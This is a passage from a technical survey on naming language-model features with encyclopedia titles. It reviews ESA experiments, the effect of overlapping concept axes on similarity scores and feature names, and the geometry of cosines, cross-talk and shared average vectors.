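In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model with more than 33,000 named concepts. The model's score for each possible output token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. They call a model interpretable only if the named concepts account for at least a set share of each prediction and the remainder is reported. They trained Steerling-8B to work this way, but someone who applies encyclopedia titles to an existing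 model has no such guarantee and has to choose the rules with care.

A rule that always returns the nearest title hides cases where no title fits. It would title the feature for "There is" just as it titles the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and a reader who saw only the two titles couldn't tell which one to trust. A titled dictionary needs an option to leave a feature unnamed, as Network Dissection does with a unit when no concept passes its threshold.

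The threshold has to allow for luck, because the best of many titles will fit fairly well by chance. If n title vectors pointed in random directions in a space of d dimensions, the highest cosine between any of them and an unrelated feature would be about

√(2 ln n / d)

With 171,332 random title vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction's best match would have a cosine of 0.08, about five times the typical cosine for a single title. Real title vectors are not random, and some models give high cosines to almost any pair of texts. It is safer to measure chance scores by running random directions, or features with shuffled entries, through the same procedure.

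A score can also be well above chance and still leave most of the feature unexplained. If the best title has cosine s with a feature, a share 1 − s² of the feature's squared length remains unexplained. In this example, a cosine of 0.3 would be far above 0.08 but would leave 91 percent unexplained. A namer should report this share along with the title.

Adding more titles reduces the remainder, but the remainder becomes meaningless if there is no limit on their number. Once the title vectors span the whole space, which takes as few as 4,096 of them here, a weighted sum of titles can match any direction exactly, even a random one. *Verbalizable Representations* addresses the same problem for its token directions by allowing only a few at a time and no negative weights.

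Even a properly measured remainder could mean that the encyclopedia lacks the right title, that it has the title but the vector for it is poor, or that the feature has no single meaning. One way to find out is to add a candidate to the dictionary and see whether the remainder shrinks on new examples. *Concept Tokens* (2026) suggests a way to do this for a concept without an article. It trains the vector of a new token using only written definitions of the concept, while the model stays frozen. Someone could write a short article for the missing concept, train a token on it, and add both to the dictionary, though nobody seems to have tried this with encyclopedia titles.

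A small remainder can mislead as well. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The calculation would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable and leave nothing unexplained, but the label would still be incomplete. A title's vector could have the same problem, because it contains whatever the model associates with the title's words.

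## Whether overlap between concepts harms similarity scores

Most of the argument about overlap in ESA has been about relatedness scores, which researchers such as Hassan and Mihalcea judge by how closely they match human ratings. If overlapping articles make poor axes, ESA's scores should match human ratings less closely when its axes overlap more.

### Wikipedia against the Open Directory

Gabrilovich and Markovitch tested ESA on words and short texts. For words they used WordSimilarity-353, a set of 353 noun pairs, each rated by 13 to 16 people from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (closely related or identical). For texts they used 50 news items of 51 to 126 words from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. Students at the University of Adelaide had rated all 1,225 pairs of these items.

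The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the average human ratings, using rank correlation for the words and ordinary (Pearson) correlation for the news items. When Gabrilovich and Markovitch split the word raters into two groups, the groups' averages correlated at 0.90, which gives a rough idea of how well a program could do.

| Method | Word pairs | News items |
|---|---|---|
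| Plain word counts | – | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| WordNet (a lexical database) | 0.35 | – |
| Roget's Thesaurus | 0.55 | – |
| Latent semantic analysis | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ESA with the Open Directory | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ESA with Wikipedia (March 2006) | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In the Open Directory version, each category, such as Top/Computers/Artificial Intelligence, served as one axis, and its text came from the websites listed under it. Gabrilovich and Markovitch gave two reasons why Wikipedia did better. One was the lack of independence mentioned in the first section, since a broad category includes narrower ones. The other was that Wikipedia articles are mostly clean prose, while the Open Directory's text was noisy because they had crawled every website in the directory to get enough of it.

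Their experiment can't separate these two causes, because the Open Directory had both faults. Separating them would require another comparison, such as clean text arranged in a hierarchy or the same directory without its broad categories, and they report neither. The two collections also differed in date and coverage. Only the gap on word pairs is clearly more than chance (p = 0.0044). The gap on the news items was 0.03 (p = 0.07).

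A hierarchy could still distort similarity scores, because overlapping axes count the same subject several times and so tilt the scores towards whatever the collection covers most densely. Suppose a directory has three nearly identical categories for astronomy and one for cookery. A text equally about both subjects has the weights (1, 1, 1, 1), a text about astronomy has (1, 1, 1, 0), and a text about cookery has (0, 0, 0, 1). The mixed text has a cosine of 0.87 with the astronomy text but only 0.50 with the cookery text. With one axis for each subject, both cosines would be 0.71.

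### Merged articles, news stories and random vectors

Stein and Anderka (2009), in *Collection-Relative Representations*, tested the explanation, which they call the concept hypothesis, by changing the axes and leaving the rest of ESA alone. The hypothesis holds that each index document describes exactly one concept and that these concepts are "orthogonal". Stein and Anderka attribute it to a 2007 paper by Gabrilovich and Markovitch, and don't say whether "orthogonal" means perpendicular vectors or separate subjects.

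They built ESA on four index collections:

- English Wikipedia articles, as of September 2008.
- Merged articles, where each index document joins ten Wikipedia articles picked at random and so has no single subject.
- Stories from the Reuters news agency, many of which presumably cover the same events.
- Random vectors, whose entries come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution and have no subject at all.

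Stein and Anderka's baseline was the cosine between the two texts' plain word vectors, with no index collection. It used only term frequency (tf), without idf, which gives rare words more weight. The runs with random vectors also used tf alone, because random vectors have no sensible document frequencies. Stein and Anderka added a Wikipedia run without idf for comparison.

The experiment began with the same 50 news items that Gabrilovich and Markovitch had used. The baseline's correlation with human ratings was 0.717. The table shows the correlation for each index collection at different numbers of index documents.

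| Index documents | Wikipedia, tf-idf | Merged articles, tf-idf | Reuters, tf-idf | Wikipedia, tf | Random vectors, tf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.767 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| 10,000 | 0.784 | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| 50,000 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.802 | 0.732 | 0.717 |
| 100,000 | 0.782 | 0.769 | 0.800 | 0.732 | 0.717 |
| 150,000 | 0.781 | 0.769 | 0.800 | 0.734 | 0.717 |
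| 200,000 | 0.781 | 0.777 | 0.800 | 0.732 | 0.717 |

They then tested search on TREC-8, a standard collection of 528,155 documents and 50 queries, with human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. They measured mean average precision, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top. The baseline scored 0.110.

| Index documents | Wikipedia, tf-idf | Merged articles, tf-idf | Reuters, tf-idf | Wikipedia, tf | Random vectors, tf |
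|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.138 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| 10,000 | 0.160 | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

Stein and Anderka conclude that the concept hypothesis is false. In their view, the number of index documents matters more than the subjects of those documents or how cleanly the subjects are divided. On the news items, using more than 10,000 index documents makes little difference.

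The Reuters result is good evidence that similarity scores don't need an encyclopedia or axes with separate subjects. The merged articles are weaker evidence than they look, because each merged document contains ten articles, so in any row of the tables the merged collection contains ten times as many articles as Wikipedia does.

Splitting the text by subject does help when one compares equal numbers of articles, which Stein and Anderka don't do. On the news items, 10,000 articles score 0.784 as separate axes but 0.738 when merged into 1,000. For 100,000 articles, the figures are 0.782 and 0.767. In the search test, 10,000 articles score 0.160 separately and 0.120 merged. However, the benefit might come from having more axes rather than purer ones.

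The random vectors are the clearest evidence that orthogonality doesn't explain why ESA works. Random directions in a space with one dimension per word are nearly perpendicular, while the vectors for real articles on related topics are not. If perpendicular axes made ESA work, the random vectors should have done best. But they did worst, even when the Wikipedia vectors also had no idf weighting.

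Some of ESA's apparent lead over plain word vectors in the news table may also come from idf weighting, which gives rare words more weight and needs no concepts. Without idf, Wikipedia's score at 200,000 documents falls from 0.781 to 0.732, only 0.015 above the baseline. The baseline doesn't use idf, and Stein and Anderka don't report one that does.

### The reply from ESA's creators

Egozi and colleagues, who include both creators of ESA, objected in a brief 2011 response that the critics had tested only one application, text similarity, on one very small and uniform set of 50 news documents. The use of news documents might also explain why Reuters, another news source, made the best index collection.

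They were answering a separate paper by the same critics, Anderka and Stein (2009), which *Econo-ESA in semantic text similarity* (Rahutomo and Aritsugi, 2014) also describes as using only the 50 documents. The objection doesn't apply to the TREC-8 runs in *Collection-Relative Representations*, which used half a million documents and a different task. The point about Reuters may still apply to those runs, since the TREC-8 documents are also mostly news.

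Egozi and colleagues also pointed out that an index built on Wikipedia or the Open Directory gives concepts that people can read. The critics measured only similarity scores, so their results don't refute this. Nobody could write a sensible title for an axis made of ten unrelated articles or of random numbers.

Egozi and colleagues had already tested ESA alone on TREC-8, where it reached a mean average precision of 0.1760, compared with 0.2481 for a standard keyword formula. All the figures in the critics' search table are well below the keyword formula's score. The table shows how the index collections rank against each other, but it doesn't show that any of them improves on a good search engine.

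For the query "salvaging shipwreck treasure", ESA's third result was a report about divers who had found artifacts in the wreck of a Roman ship. The report contained none of the words in the query, but the top ten encyclopedia titles for both the query and the report included Shipwreck, Wreck diving and Maritime archaeology. These subjects are closely related, and their overlap gave ESA several ways to match the report to the query.

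For the query "Estonia economy", ESA returned a report about an Estonian cyclist's Olympic gold medal. The query and the report again shared three of their top ten titles, this time about Estonia at the Olympic Games of 2000, 2004 and 2006. Those articles don't contain the word "economy", but they ranked highly for the query because they mention Estonia so often. Since Wikipedia has a separate article for each Games, one bad association counted three times, as the astronomy categories did in the earlier example.

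### Why random vectors match plain word counts

A short derivation explains most of what Stein and Anderka found. Let A be a matrix with one row per word and one column per index document, and let A′ be its transpose, which swaps rows and columns. If x is the vector of word weights for a text, the text's ESA vector is A′x. The inner product of the ESA vectors of two texts x and y is then

(A′x)′(A′y) = x′AA′y

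and dividing by the lengths of the two ESA vectors gives the cosine.

The product AA′ is a table with one row and one column for every word. The entry for two words is the sum, over all articles, of the product of their weights, so it is high when the words tend to occur in the same articles. The articles affect the score only through this table.

Stein and Anderka use this expression to show that ESA is closely related to the generalized vector space model, a search method from 1985. Both compare texts using a table of word co-occurrence, but the older method builds the table from the documents it searches, while ESA builds it from Wikipedia.

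The small table of three articles in the first section shows how this works. "Fur" and "mouse" are different words, so their plain word vectors have a cosine of zero. But both occur in Mouse (rodent), with weights 0.80 and 0.59, so their entry in AA′ is 0.47. Dividing by the lengths of the two words' ESA vectors gives a cosine of 0.55. ESA relates different words to each other entirely through entries like this one, which lie off the diagonal of AA′. (The diagonal has one entry for each word with itself, and affects how much that word counts.)

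Now suppose that A has n random columns, with independent entries that have mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of AA′ is a sum of n squares, so it is close to n. Every other entry is a sum of n products that are positive or negative with equal probability. These mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of only √n. For large n, AA′ is therefore close to n times the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and

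x′AA′y ≈ n (x′y)

Dividing by the lengths cancels the factor n and leaves the cosine of the plain word vectors. The typical error in that cosine is at most about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 random vectors, 0.01 for 10,000 and 0.004 for 50,000. This fits the news results, where the score for random vectors rose from 0.703 to 0.716 and then to the baseline of 0.717.

Stein and Anderka saw the success of random vectors as a sign that an index collection needs little meaning. They suggested that this success might depend on stability, a statistical property of the normal distribution. The derivation requires only that the vectors' entries be independent, with mean zero and the same finite variance, so it doesn't need stability. On this account, using random vectors was a roundabout way of comparing the texts word by word, not a substitute for using Wikipedia's articles.

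The argument about the identity matrix doesn't explain why 10,000 random vectors scored 0.132 in the search experiment, well above the baseline of 0.110. Random vectors should approach the baseline from below, because errors in the cosines should disturb the ranking. With only 1,000 vectors, the highest-scoring of half a million irrelevant documents could by chance reach a cosine of about 0.16 without sharing a word with the query, yet that run still scored 0.109. Stein and Anderka don't discuss the gap or report a significance test, and with 50 queries some of it may be chance.

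The derivation also predicts that random vectors would fail on word pairs. Any two different words have a plain cosine of zero, so ESA with enough random vectors would score every such pair near zero, however similar people judged the words to be. ESA with Wikipedia's articles reached 0.75 on the word pairs. Stein and Anderka tested only longer texts, which can share words, so their results don't show that the choice of index collection is unimportant in general. It should matter most when the texts share no words.

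In *Insights into Explicit Semantic Analysis*, Gottron, Anderka and Stein (2011) later supported the criticism with a probabilistic model of term weights. They used it to explain some of the odd results and to show how the size and composition of the index collection affect the scores. According to Rahutomo and Aritsugi, Gottron and colleagues also proposed choosing an index collection on the same topic as the texts to be compared. That would fit the good results of Reuters on news, and it is a partial retreat from the idea that only size matters.

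### How much overlap ESA needs

ESA's weights are never negative, so two article columns are orthogonal only if no word has a positive weight in both. If every pair of articles were orthogonal, each word's ESA vector would have a single non-zero coordinate. Two words would then have a cosine of 1 if they came from the same article and 0 otherwise. The word "mouse", for example, could not belong to both the article on the rodent and the article on the computer accessory.

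ESA can give graded scores to single words only because its articles share vocabulary. If they shared none, ESA's pruning rules, which drop words that occur in fewer than three articles, would leave an empty table.

Too much overlap is just as bad. If all the articles were identical, every text that shared a word with them would get an ESA vector pointing in the same direction, and all the cosines would be 1. A useful collection has an amount of overlap between these extremes, but the derivation doesn't determine how much.

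An experiment by Egozi and colleagues suggests that search benefits from some redundancy. They tried to improve each query's list of titles by testing how well the titles separated passages that were probably relevant from passages that probably weren't. One version started with an empty list and added each title unless it worsened the separation, which let redundant titles in. Another started with the full list and removed each title unless removing it worsened the separation, which eliminated redundant titles.

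Both versions improved on the original list, but the one that kept redundant titles consistently did better. Egozi and colleagues give a plausible reason. Either of two similar titles might be enough to separate a handful of example passages, so the program drops one, even though it would have helped find more documents in the full collection.

It is also possible to cancel the overlap completely. The table A′A holds the inner products between articles, and the usual correction puts its inverse between the two ESA vectors:

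(A′x)′(A′A)⁻¹(A′y)

If there are as many articles as words, and no article's vector is a weighted sum of the others, this simplifies to x′y, the plain comparison of words. With fewer articles than words, the same comparison is limited to the parts of the texts that weighted sums of articles can reproduce. Removing the overlap therefore loses most of what ESA adds, since "fur" and "mouse" would again be largely unrelated. This follows from the algebra rather than from an experiment.

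### Adding the relations between titles

Researchers who wanted to improve ESA's scores added connections between articles rather than removing them. They objected that ESA misses relations between words that occur in different but related articles. *Non-Orthogonal Explicit Semantic Analysis* (Aggarwal, Asooja and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of "football" and "soccer", which share none of their five strongest titles.

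| "football" | "soccer" |
|---|---|
| FIFA | History of soccer in the United States |
| Football | Soccer in the United States |
| History of association football | United States Soccer Federation |
| Football in England | North American Soccer League (1968–84) |
| Association football | United Soccer Leagues |

The full ESA vectors are much longer than five entries, so their cosine needn't be zero. But ESA gives no credit for the fact that FIFA and the United States Soccer Federation are related. Aggarwal and colleagues add this credit with a table C, which holds a relatedness score for every pair of titles. If w₁ and w₂ are the ESA vectors of two words, the new score is

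w₁′ C w₂, with C = E′E

where each column of E is a vector that describes one article. This is the same as the double sum in the first section, with the cross terms that ESA's ordinary cosine leaves out.

They tried four ways of describing an article. The first counts its words, the second counts its links, and the third uses the ESA vector of its title. The fourth, called DiSER, uses the places where links to the article occur across Wikipedia. DiSER separates subjects that share a name, because each link leads to one particular article. They first checked each method on 420 pairs of Wikipedia subjects that people had ranked by relatedness, then used it inside ESA and evaluated the result on WordSimilarity-353 and MT287, a newer set of 287 word pairs. The figures in the table are all rank correlations with human judgements.

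| How the method relates two articles | Wikipedia subjects | WordSimilarity-353 | MT287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't (ordinary ESA) | – | 0.660 | 0.507 |
| Words in the articles | 0.510 | 0.666 | 0.509 |
| Links in the articles | 0.637 | 0.670 | 0.516 |
| ESA vectors of the titles | 0.661 | 0.681 | 0.541 |
| DiSER | 0.781 | 0.696 | 0.572 |

All four versions beat ordinary ESA, and the methods that were better at relating Wikipedia subjects improved word similarity scores more. Aggarwal and colleagues found the same order, apart from one tie, in four other word collections, although three of these are drawn from WordSimilarity-353. They report no significance tests, but such a regular pattern would be unlikely if the gains were only noise.

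Shared words, the kind of overlap that a cosine between two of ESA's columns measures, were almost useless. They raised the scores by 0.006 and 0.002. The algebra suggests why. If E held the same weights as A, the new score would be

x′A(A′A)A′y = x′(AA′)²y

Squaring AA′ relates two words if each shares an article with the same third word. In the small table, "fur" and "screen" never occur in the same article, so ESA scores them at zero. Squaring raises their score to 0.19, because "fur" occurs with "mouse" the animal and "screen" with "mouse" the device. Squaring works well for "football" and "soccer", but it also creates false connections through ambiguous words. DiSER avoids many of these because it compares links rather than words.

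Polajnar, Aggarwal and colleagues had tried a similar correction two years earlier, in *Improving ESA with Document Similarity* (2013). They accept that orthogonality doesn't explain ESA's success, and note that many Wikipedia articles cover related subjects anyway. For example, in their collection of 10,000 articles, "cup" had 250 associated titles, the most they allowed, but "tableware" had only four: Silver, Civilization, Plastic and Blackface. The cosine between the two words was 0.0175, and it rose to 0.0400 after they added titles related to those four, including Chopsticks and Copper.

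Polajnar and colleagues' ordinary ESA scored 0.648 on WordSimilarity-353. Relating the articles through latent semantic analysis raised the score to 0.665, and combining two versions of that method raised it to 0.674. Another way of relating the articles made practically no difference. They chose a small collection, where many words would have few titles, because they expected relating the articles to help most there. They also tuned the method on the same word pairs, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

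Gabrilovich and Markovitch had already tried something like this in 2009, adding to each article's weight half the total weight of the articles that linked to it. This made almost no difference to relatedness scores. They explained that these scores use all the concepts, so the related articles already have some weight of their own. The links did help in sorting texts into categories, where they kept only the ten strongest concepts for each text. Together with the "tableware" example, this suggests that relations between concepts matter most when a text or word has few titles to begin with.

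The gains are also small compared with the effect of other choices. Using the whole collection, Polajnar and colleagues got 0.65 with tf-idf weights and 0.72 with BM25F, a weighting formula from search engines. That 0.07 improvement is about twice the best gain that Aggarwal and colleagues got on the same word pairs. Aggarwal and colleagues' best score, 0.696, is also below the 0.75 that Gabrilovich and Markovitch reported for ESA with no correction, though the comparison is rough because the two versions used different copies of Wikipedia and different processing. *A Semantic Relatedness Measure Based on Combined Encyclopedic, Ontological and Collocational Knowledge* reports a later improvement to 0.79 from combining ESA with WordNet and data on which words occur together.

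Overlap therefore seems to cost ESA a few hundredths of correlation on most of these tests, and ESA couldn't work without some of it.

### Scores that ignore the titles

None of these experiments tested whether the titles are right. If someone shuffled Wikipedia's titles, so that the article on inflation was called Jaguar XK, ESA's scores wouldn't change, because the program compares only weights. Gabrilovich and Markovitch say in a footnote that they use titles only as a convenient way to refer to articles. Of the methods described here, only the version by Aggarwal and colleagues that compares titles would give different scores.

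A more general argument uses rotations. If R is a rotation matrix, then RR′ is the identity, so replacing A with AR gives

(AR)(AR)′ = ARR′A′ = AA′

Rotating the axes leaves every score the same, but each new axis mixes many articles and has no natural title. Similarly, the image network in Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment worked as before but lost most of its concept detectors. A relatedness test gives a titled dictionary and any of its rotations the same scores, so good scores are no evidence that the names are good.

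The merged articles scored nearly as well as Wikipedia, even though no one could name their axes. So the small effect of overlap on these scores is weak evidence of how overlap affects naming, where two overlapping titles may both fit the same feature.

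## What overlap between concepts does to the naming of a feature

A feature's name depends only on its highest coordinate, whereas a relatedness score uses every coordinate, so two overlapping titles compete for the name. Nobody seems to have measured how often overlap among encyclopedia titles gives a feature the wrong name. The geometry of the direction route shows what can go wrong. The three worked cases of football, physics and their neighbours are derived from that geometry with invented numbers and are not experimental findings.

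### Similarity reading and decomposition

Let c₁, …, cₙ be the vectors of the titles, each scaled to length 1, and let d be the direction of a feature. A similarity reading compares the feature with one title at a time:

sᵢ = cᵢ · d

If d also has length 1, sᵢ is the cosine. A decomposition writes the feature as a weighted sum of titles and finds all the weights together:

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

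A real feature would usually leave a remainder that no title accounts for. If the remainder is perpendicular to all the titles, it doesn't affect the inner products, so we can ignore it here.

Putting the second formula into the first gives

s = Gw, where G[i, j] = cᵢ · cⱼ

G is the Gram matrix, a table of the inner products of every pair of titles, with ones on the diagonal. (ESA's table A′A is the Gram matrix of its article columns.) For one title, the formula is sᵢ = wᵢ plus the sum of G[i, j] wⱼ over all other titles j. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of extra sum cross-talk. The sum is zero for every possible feature only if G is the identity matrix, meaning all the titles are perpendicular. Otherwise s and w can differ, and someone who reads one as the other will make mistakes.

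### A feature that matches one title

Suppose the feature is exactly the first title, so d = c₁. Then s₁ is 1, and every other title's score is its cosine with c₁, which is below 1 unless the two vectors have the same direction. The highest cosine therefore picks the right title however much the titles overlap, so this simplest kind of naming doesn't require orthogonal axes.

They do affect the margin. A rival title whose cosine with c₁ is r loses by only 1 − r, and no one can measure a feature's direction perfectly. If the measured direction is c₁ + e, the rival c₂ wins when e · (c₂ − c₁) exceeds 1 − r. Since c₂ − c₁ has length √(2 − 2r), the part of the error that points from the right title towards the rival must be longer than

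√((1 − r) / 2)

| Cosine between the two titles | Margin | Error needed to change the name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Random noise rarely makes a rival title win, because it spreads over all the dimensions. In a space of 768 dimensions, noise as long as the feature has a typical component of only 0.036 in any one direction. It would almost never make a rival win if the rival's cosine similarity to the correct title were 0.8, and would do so about one time in forty if the similarity were 0.99. An error that consistently favors the rival is more dangerous. SBERT's vector for "Manhattan Project" has this kind of error, since it is closer to New York than to nuclear weapons, and averaging over more measurements wouldn't remove it.

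The argument also assumes that the feature and the right title have almost the same vector. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found that this can fail for mathematical concepts even when overlap isn't a problem. Gangloff made a vector for each concept by averaging a model's activations on texts about it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. He then used the Jacobian lens to find the direction that most raises the probability of each concept's name, and checked which of the 12 name directions had the highest cosine with each concept vector. Guessing would be right 8 percent of the time.

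Counting only single-token names, the nearest name in a middle layer of a 32-billion-parameter model was correct for 81 percent of emotions but only 27 percent of mathematical concepts. Near the last layer, the figures were 88 and 82 percent. Most of the mathematical vectors had cosines of only 0.01 or 0.02 with the directions for their own names, so even an unrelated name could be nearer than the correct one. The experiment had only 15 single-token mathematical names, and encyclopedia titles would need a different kind of vector. Still, it suggests that a poor vector for the correct title can do more harm than a competing title whose vector is good.

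### Reading the rest of the list

People who use a list of titles usually read past the top one. Suppose "football" and "sport" have a cosine of 0.8, and a feature is purely football. Its weights on the two titles are w = (1, 0), but its similarities to them are s = (1, 0.8). A reader who treats the 0.8 as a second component counts sport twice, once as part of football and once by itself.

The 0.8 is a correct measure of similarity, because football's vector equals 0.8 times the vector for sport plus 0.6 times a perpendicular part that has no title. Adding the feature to an activation raises the activation's score on sport by 0.8. The similarity reading therefore shows how the feature changes the scores on other titles, while the decomposition gives titles whose vectors can be combined to build the feature.

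Such side effects can change a model's answers. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes in two Llama models from pairs of opposites such as beautiful and ugly. They added one axis to the activations for a word and asked the model to rate that word on the other axes. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful, for example, made the model more likely to call it soft. The size of these side effects correlated with the cosines between the axes. The side effects were much smaller in the larger model, but so was the effect on the intended axis. A list that gave only the weight on "beautiful" would not have predicted the change in softness.

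A title can be an ingredient of a feature even if its score is zero, just as it can score high without being a separate ingredient. For example, the feature with weights w = (1, −0.8) on football and sport is what remains of football after removing everything it shares with sport. Its inner products with the two titles are 0.36 and 0. Dividing by the feature's length, 0.6, gives cosines of 0.6 and 0, so sport scores zero despite its large negative weight.

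Features of this sort may be common. Park and colleagues proposed that a model represents a narrow concept as the broader one plus a perpendicular refinement, according to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026). Nava and Wyart found roughly this pattern in the output vectors of Gemma 2B and in a model based only on how often words occur together. Gangloff did not find it for mathematical structures, so it may not hold for every subject.

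*Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* gives a real example of this ambiguity. For the sentence "The bias in these AI systems presents a serious issue", the top three categories were Artificial intelligence, Machine learning, and Computing and society. These subjects overlap so much that we can't tell from their scores whether the vector contains three concepts or one concept under three names. None of the three titles mentions bias, the main subject of the sentence.

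### Two concepts or one

Overlap causes a deeper problem when a feature mixes concepts. Let "physics" be the vector (1, 0) and "chemistry" (0, 1), and let "science" lie midway between them at (0.71, 0.71). A feature that is the sum of physics and chemistry, scaled to length 1, has the similarity reading

s = (0.71, 0.71, 1.00)

Science gets the highest score, a perfect one, although the feature was built without it. A decomposition doesn't settle the name either, because the Gram matrix of these three titles has no inverse, so the weights have no unique solution. The weights (0.71, 0.71, 0) rebuild the feature exactly, but so do (0, 0, 1) and (0.35, 0.35, 0.50).

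Science is the answer with the fewest titles, but a preference for short descriptions isn't evidence about the network. Reading the texts that activate the feature might help, because a person can see whether they discuss science in general or one branch at a time. The title Physical chemistry would presumably also lie between the two branches. The sum of two vectors doesn't show whether the feature responds to either subject or mainly to texts that combine them.

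Shi and colleagues give a starker example of lost information, with three feature directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none is present, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two cases apart.

The science example generalises. Suppose a feature is an equal mixture of k perpendicular concepts, and another title has cosine r with each of them. Each concept in the mixture scores 1/√k and the other title scores r√k, so the other title scores higher whenever r is greater than 1/k. This threshold falls from 0.5 with two concepts to 0.2 with five.

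When a feature combines five sports and the highest-scoring title is Sport, the name is a fair summary. A name chosen this way would be misleading for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, like Shu and colleagues' example, which fired for Korean text, HTTP requests and two other kinds of input. If a title such as Internet forum had a cosine of 0.3 with each of the four, it would score higher than any of them, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the neuron was a mixture.

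### Whether lack of room forces concepts to overlap

A common explanation for overlap is that networks have more concepts than dimensions. This does rule out making all the concepts perpendicular, but it accounts for only very small cosines. For n vectors in m dimensions, with n greater than m, the Welch bound states that the largest cosine, ignoring signs, must be at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

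For the 3,467 Wikipedia categories at depth 3 in a space of 768 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two category vectors must be at least 0.032 (the Welch bound), an angle of about 88 degrees. For all 171,332 of ESA's articles in the same space, the bound is 0.036.

The bound is only a minimum, and *Coherence Optimization and Best Complex Antipodal Spherical Codes* (2014) notes that no arrangement can reach it once there are too many vectors. But even if the 3,467 vectors pointed in random directions, the largest cosine among their six million pairs would be only about 0.2.

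The small overlaps add up. A result from Shi and colleagues on the sum of all the squared overlaps implies that an average title's squared cosines with the other 3,466 titles total at least 3.5, compared with 1 for its squared cosine with itself. A calculation that used the whole list would therefore pick up a lot of cross-talk. Naming is less affected, because if the cross-talk were spread evenly, no other title would score more than about 0.03.

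A shortage of dimensions therefore cannot be the main cause of a cosine of 0.8 between two titles. Kozlowski and Boutyline, for example, built only 32 axes in spaces of 3,072 and 8,192 dimensions, so all of the axes could easily have been perpendicular. If they had been, any three directions could have accounted for at most about 9 percent of their total variance. The three main directions accounted for more than 45 percent in the smaller model and more than 33 percent in the larger one. The cosines between axes also closely followed the associations of 1,750 people who had rated words on the same scales.

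*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions because the network lacks room from features that share them because they are related in the data. But the two causes can work together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, words on related subjects formed clear clusters. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

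Prieto and colleagues explain that overlap can help when words tend to occur together. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, either word helps the network reconstruct the other. A shortage of dimensions encourages overlap, and the statistics of the text determine which words overlap. Language models are usually trained with weight decay too, so extra dimensions alone might not separate their concepts.

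The idea that concepts are directions also doesn't guarantee that different concepts have clearly different directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two features can have almost the same direction and still be read separately. They have to be nearly perpendicular only if the vectors that represent and read them have lengths close to 1.

### Cosines that include a shared average

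Measured cosines are often far larger than either related meanings or lack of room would explain. The table gives the average cosine between pairs of vectors. Luisto's *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) measured the token vectors, *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) measured the invoice texts, and Gangloff measured the mathematical concepts.

| Vectors | Model | Average cosine |
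|---|---|---|
| Input vectors of tokens | RoBERTa base | 0.02 |
| Input vectors of tokens | GPT-2 | 0.27 |
| Input vectors of tokens | DistilBERT | 0.53 |
| Invoice texts | SBERT | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Invoice texts | DeBERTa | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Mathematical concepts, before subtracting their average | Four recent open models | about 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Mathematical concepts, after subtracting their average | The same four models | about 0 |

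Invoices resemble one another, which may partly explain the SBERT and DeBERTa figures. But random pairs of tokens from a vocabulary are usually unrelated, and their DistilBERT vectors still have an average cosine of 0.53.

The usual cause is an average vector that all the others contain. Suppose that every vector is the sum of this average and a part of its own, that the separate parts are perpendicular to the average and to one another, and that each is a times as long as the average. Two unrelated vectors then have a cosine of

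1 / (1 + a²)

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this ratio for the average activations of different tokens. In GPT-2, it was about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last. On these assumptions, unrelated tokens would have cosines of about 0.61 in the early and middle layers and 0.92 in the last.

Sometimes the shared part has little to do with meaning. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work on the vectors models use to score possible next tokens, which traced their shared part to a detail of Adam, a common training algorithm. Those vectors are spread almost evenly around their own centre, but that centre is not at zero. In Gangloff's concept vectors, by contrast, the shared part reflected a style of writing. When Gangloff added one of the uncorrected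 vectors to a model at high strength, the model produced strings of words common in proofs, such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then".

Subtracting the average makes a large difference to naming. Gangloff used a model with 7 billion parameters to compare how texts about a narrow mathematical structure score on a broader structure that includes it and on an unrelated one. Each figure is a fraction of the score that texts about the broader or unrelated structure itself receive.

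| How Gangloff built the concept vectors | Score on the broader structure | Score on an unrelated structure |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the average of non-mathematical texts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Subtracting the average over all the concepts | 0.76 | −0.03 |

With the first construction, a text about rings scored almost as high on any other mathematical topic as on the broader structures that rings belong to. A broader structure scored higher than an unrelated one in 63 percent of comparisons with that construction and in 90 percent with the second.

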